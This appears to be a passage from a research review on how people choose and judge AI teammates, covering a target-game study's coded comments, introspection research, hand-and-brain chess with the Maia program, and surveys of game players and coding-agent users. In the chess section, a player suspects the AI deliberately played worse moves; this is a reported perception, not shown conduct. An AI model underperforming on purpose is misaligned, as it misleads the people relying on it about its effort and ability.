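When people explain a choice in their own words, they can mention things that a questionnaire's designers didn't think to ask about. Players of the target game mostly wrote about whether the AI was a good teammate. They rarely wrote that it played like them, although their ratings of similarity helped predict which AI they chose. People interviewed about other games talk about being understood, but they also talk a lot about skill and control.

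### What players wrote after choosing

Mayer and colleagues turned players' written reasons for choosing a bot into counts. Four raters marked each comment as positive or negative and summed up its description of the bot in a word or short phrase. A language-processing program then merged different wordings of the same idea and cut longer phrases to one word. After a manual check, three raters matched these words to the questionnaire's eight statements.

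Most comments were about teamwork. Players often described the Ignorant agent as a poor teammate, and they also frequently mentioned teamwork when discussing the other four agents. They rarely mentioned ease, fun or similarity of style, although all three predicted the choice of partner when targets were plentiful, and similarity was one of the two strongest predictors when targets were scarce.

The way comments were counted may explain part of this. One player described covering one area of the field "like me and the blue bot would". This clearly describes a similar style, but Mayer and colleagues list it as an example of teaming, presumably because the player also wrote "we were a team". They also list the comment about a bot that "would get out of the way" under teaming, but put a very similar comment, about a bot that let the player have any target they wanted, under intentionality.

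These examples are grouped under broader headings than the counts, so the raters may have sorted the same comments differently. But each comment counted only once, so a player who wrote "team" and then gave a more specific reason could easily have been counted under teamwork alone. The three raters agreed closely (0.868, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure covers only the last step, after most of the detail had been lost.

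The game also encourages people to talk about teams. The screen shows a team score, and players wrote their comments just after rating the statement "The bot and I were a team". This can't fully explain the team talk, though, because the same questionnaire contained the words "fun", "easy" and "similar playing style", and players seldom repeated those.

### Why reasons and predictors differ

A count of reasons shows how many people thought of each one when asked, but a factor can have a large regression weight even if nobody mentions it. Suppose 60 out of 100 players write that their favourite bot was a team player and only five write that it played like them. Similarity could still have a large weight if players who found both bots equally good teammates usually picked the one they rated as more similar to themselves.

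People also tend to give only one reason, especially when a short answer is enough. Players have a specific complaint when a bot takes their target, but they may notice little when it plays the way they do.

Another possibility is that players don't know why they chose as they did. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each participant made 100 choices between options that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these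 reports with the weights that best fitted the person's choices.

The reports were quite accurate. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Some people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People also described their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices did, so they probably weren't just inferring their reasons from their choices.

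Players in the target game had a harder task. They made two choices instead of 100, and they judged their own impressions of a bot rather than attributes listed on a screen. They also had to think of the reasons themselves, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about every attribute in turn. Researchers could narrow this difference by asking players, after each choice, how much each of the eight impressions had mattered.

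In the same research, only 40 per cent of the participants seemed to weigh up all the attributes and add the results together. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. This is a reason to be careful with the regression weights for the target game, because the regression assumes that every player adds up the same eight ratings with the same weights. If some players decide on teamwork alone and others on fun alone, the fitted weights describe a mixture of players and may not fit any one of them.

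Players may also have left out similarity because it wasn't their reason for choosing a bot. If they rated a bot as similar because they already liked it, the rating would predict their choice even though similarity didn't cause it. The written comments are therefore evidence for a halo effect on the similarity ratings, but only weak evidence, because counting the comments lost so much detail.

The comments fit perceived understanding of intent better than similarity of playing style. When players praise a bot for giving way or complain that one fights for targets, they are commenting on whether it takes account of what they want. When they talk about teamwork, they may just mean that their partner understands them.

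But some players may have just wanted to be left alone. One liked the blue bot because it stayed in another part of the field, "allowing me not to feel crowded or pressured", and didn't say in that comment that the bot understood anything.

### Chess with a divided move

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners play one side. On each turn, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. Partners normally keep their roles for the whole game. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues let the player pick a role at the start of every turn, and the AI took the other one.

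The format allows very little communication. If White has two knights with four legal moves each, the word "knight" leaves eight moves open. A player who names the knight with one of those moves in mind finds out at once whether the AI had the same idea. When the AI names the piece, the player has to work out why. The game therefore tests whether the player and the AI understand each other.

The AI teammate was Maia, a chess program trained to predict the moves people make, including mistakes, instead of the best moves. The researchers set it to a rating of 1500, the level of an intermediate club player, and did not tell players how strong it was. The 21 players, 18 of them men, came from a local chess club. They were aged 18 to 29, and their ratings ranged from 400, a beginner's level, to 2200, an advanced club player's. After practising on four positions, each played one full game with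 Maia against a computer opponent rated close to their own level. They then talked through the game with a researcher who holds a chess title.

Over 1,167 moves, players chose the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. They switched roles on 405 moves (about 35 per cent), or roughly 19 times per game.

The number of switches is a poor measure of trust in the AI or willingness to work with it, because players could switch without losing faith in it. Nobody could play without the AI, and it made half of the decision in either role. Some players took the hand when they were short of time or had too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. One took it to test whether the AI would notice a piece that was under attack. Others took the brain when a mistake would have serious consequences, so that the AI could not pick a dangerous piece.

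Switching didn't improve play either. Moves after a switch weakened the player's side by an average of 0.79 pawns, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. Perhaps people switched when they were already unsure what to do. The researchers found no clear sign that positions were more critical before a switch, but a player can find a position difficult even when it isn't by a computer's measure.

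### Being understood by a chess partner

A few players talked directly about being understood. One felt that the AI "wasn't kind of understanding me". Another grew more confident during the game because the AI's decisions matched their intentions closely enough that playing together felt "streamlined".

Others found it hard to tell whether the AI had misunderstood them or played badly. One player lost a knight early on and from then on tried to limit the AI's options. Another wanted "to force the AI to do what I want it to do". For example, a brain can name the king when it has only one legal move, so the partner doesn't need to understand the plan.

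One player became convinced that the AI was making worse moves on purpose, and another thought that it could play well but sometimes chose not to. Such a player might agree that the AI understood their intentions and still not want to play with it, because a partner that understands the plan and ignores it is worse than one that missed it. The statement "The bot understood my intentions" doesn't cover whether the bot was willing to help.

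Some people were more generous about moves they couldn't explain. One player said they didn't know how good the AI's moves were, but kept relying on it because it might have looked further ahead. An unexpected move can therefore look like a misunderstanding, a mistake, sabotage or superior skill, depending on what the player already thinks of the AI.

Nargund and colleagues chose Maia partly because they expected human-like mistakes to be easier to interpret. The interviews suggest this was true only for some players. A mistake typical of a 1500-rated player may look natural to someone at that level but absurd to someone rated 2200. If players rated near 1500 felt better understood than the rest, that would link perceived understanding to actual similarity, but 21 players are too few to tell.

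### Winning and opinions of the AI

After the interview, players filled in questionnaires on how well the AI's moves aligned with their strategy, how much they trusted it, how cohesive the team was and how satisfied they were. The scales run from 0 to 6. Thirteen players won, four lost and four drew.

| Rating | Winners | Players who lost or drew | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
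| Alignment | 3.29 | 2.53 | 0.76 (−0.02 to 1.54) | 0.056 |
| Trust | 3.36 | 2.44 | 0.92 (−0.25 to 2.10) | 0.117 |
| Cohesion | 2.82 | 1.94 | 0.88 (0.12 to 1.63) | 0.025 |
| Satisfaction | – | – | 0.97 (−0.63 to 2.57) | 0.220 |

Only the difference in cohesion is statistically significant, not those in alignment and trust, and one result of that strength among four tests is weak evidence. But all four differences are in the same direction, and the sample is so small that the tests could easily miss a real effect. If winning really were associated with alignment scores 0.76 points higher, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time.

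If the differences are real, the game's result may have influenced people's opinions, or well-matched partners may have won more often. The interview could have strengthened the result's influence, because players reviewed the key moments of the game just before giving their ratings.

A third explanation is how the researchers matched opponents. The opponent was about as strong as the player, but the AI teammate always played at 1500. A player rated 900 therefore had a teammate much stronger than the opponent, and a player rated 2100 had one much weaker. Weaker players were probably more likely to win and also had better reasons to trust the AI, so winners could give higher ratings even if the result didn't influence their judgement.

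Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every player a teammate as skilled as they are and asking for ratings while the game is still even. They could then ask again after the result and see whether the ratings from winners and losers had diverged.

### What people expected from AI teammates

Before most of these experiments, Zhang, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *An Ideal Human*, surveyed 213 people and interviewed 20 about what they want from an AI teammate in multiplayer online games. Participants had mixed feelings about AI teammates but were generally positive about playing with them in future. They expected an AI teammate to be good at the game, have a shared understanding with them, be able to communicate, and behave and perform like a human. Their willingness to team up with an AI also depended on their existing attitudes to AI and their experience of working with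 other people.

Shared understanding is broader than perceived understanding of intent, because the person also has to understand the AI. Similarity of style isn't clearly on the list either, because an AI can behave like a human without playing like its own human partner.

Winning seems to have mattered a good deal to respondents in *The Participation Game* (2023), who preferred an AI to an unknown human if the AI could help them win. In the target game, by contrast, ratings of competence did not clearly influence which partner people chose. This may be because many multiplayer games have an opposing team to beat, while the target game has none. People may also think first of results when they imagine a teammate, but of how the teammate treated them once they have played together.

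*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, describes people's preferences in much the same terms as the 2021 study: competence, shared understanding, communication and human-like behaviour that helps with coordination. It isn't independent confirmation, because it reviews earlier research.

People can also mean different things by "understand". In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), players tried an AI companion in a virtual-reality game. They were impressed by how well it understood what they told it, but one complained that it "did not understand" when the conversation turned to something else. That player meant following a conversation rather than knowing what someone is trying to do in the game.

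When people are asked directly about similarity and complementarity in interviews or surveys, they tend to favor complementarity. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), eight researchers rated how strongly they agreed that people must perceive certain qualities in AI teammates used for training. Complementary skills averaged 4.13 out of 5, and seven of the eight agreed that these were needed. Thinking in a similar way averaged 3.00, with four researchers neutral and the rest evenly split. These are the opinions of a few experts, and they don't show which teammate people would choose after working with both kinds.

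Panchanadikar and Freeman interviewed 15 independent game developers, who wanted AI to complement human creative work but not to imitate it or take a direct part in it. Their view may come more from wanting to protect work they value than from concern about how well they would coordinate with an AI. A developer who doesn't want an AI to imitate their art might still prefer one that organises files the way they do.

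### People who keep using an AI

People who have used an AI for months have a better basis for saying why they continue than people who have just played a few rounds. Respondents to a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) had used coding agents, which write and change software with some independence, for a median of 12 months, and half used them every day. Their most common reasons for using the agents were to finish tasks faster (80 per cent), to hand over tedious work (64 per cent) and to explore unfamiliar code or technologies (54 per cent).

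These reasons explain why people use coding agents at all more than why they prefer one to another. Being understood could still matter indirectly, because an agent that understands a request the first time saves time on corrections. But 91 per cent of respondents used at least two agents, so many may never have had to choose a favourite.

Long-term users also want to be able to steer an AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combines observations with a survey, found that experienced developers keep control of their coding agents. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) reports interviews with two people who had spent several months with AI characters in a live multiplayer game. Players wanted characters that stayed coherent and were easy to influence when necessary. Two interviews are very little evidence, and such characters are more like companions than task partners.

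This wish for control corresponds to what Klein and colleagues call directability, and it fits the kitchen experiment, in which people were most likely to choose the cook whose priorities they could set. Having control may also make it less important in some kinds of work that the AI seems to understand the person's intent. A developer can read an agent's changes and reject them if it has misunderstood the request, but a player in the target game cannot get a stolen target back.
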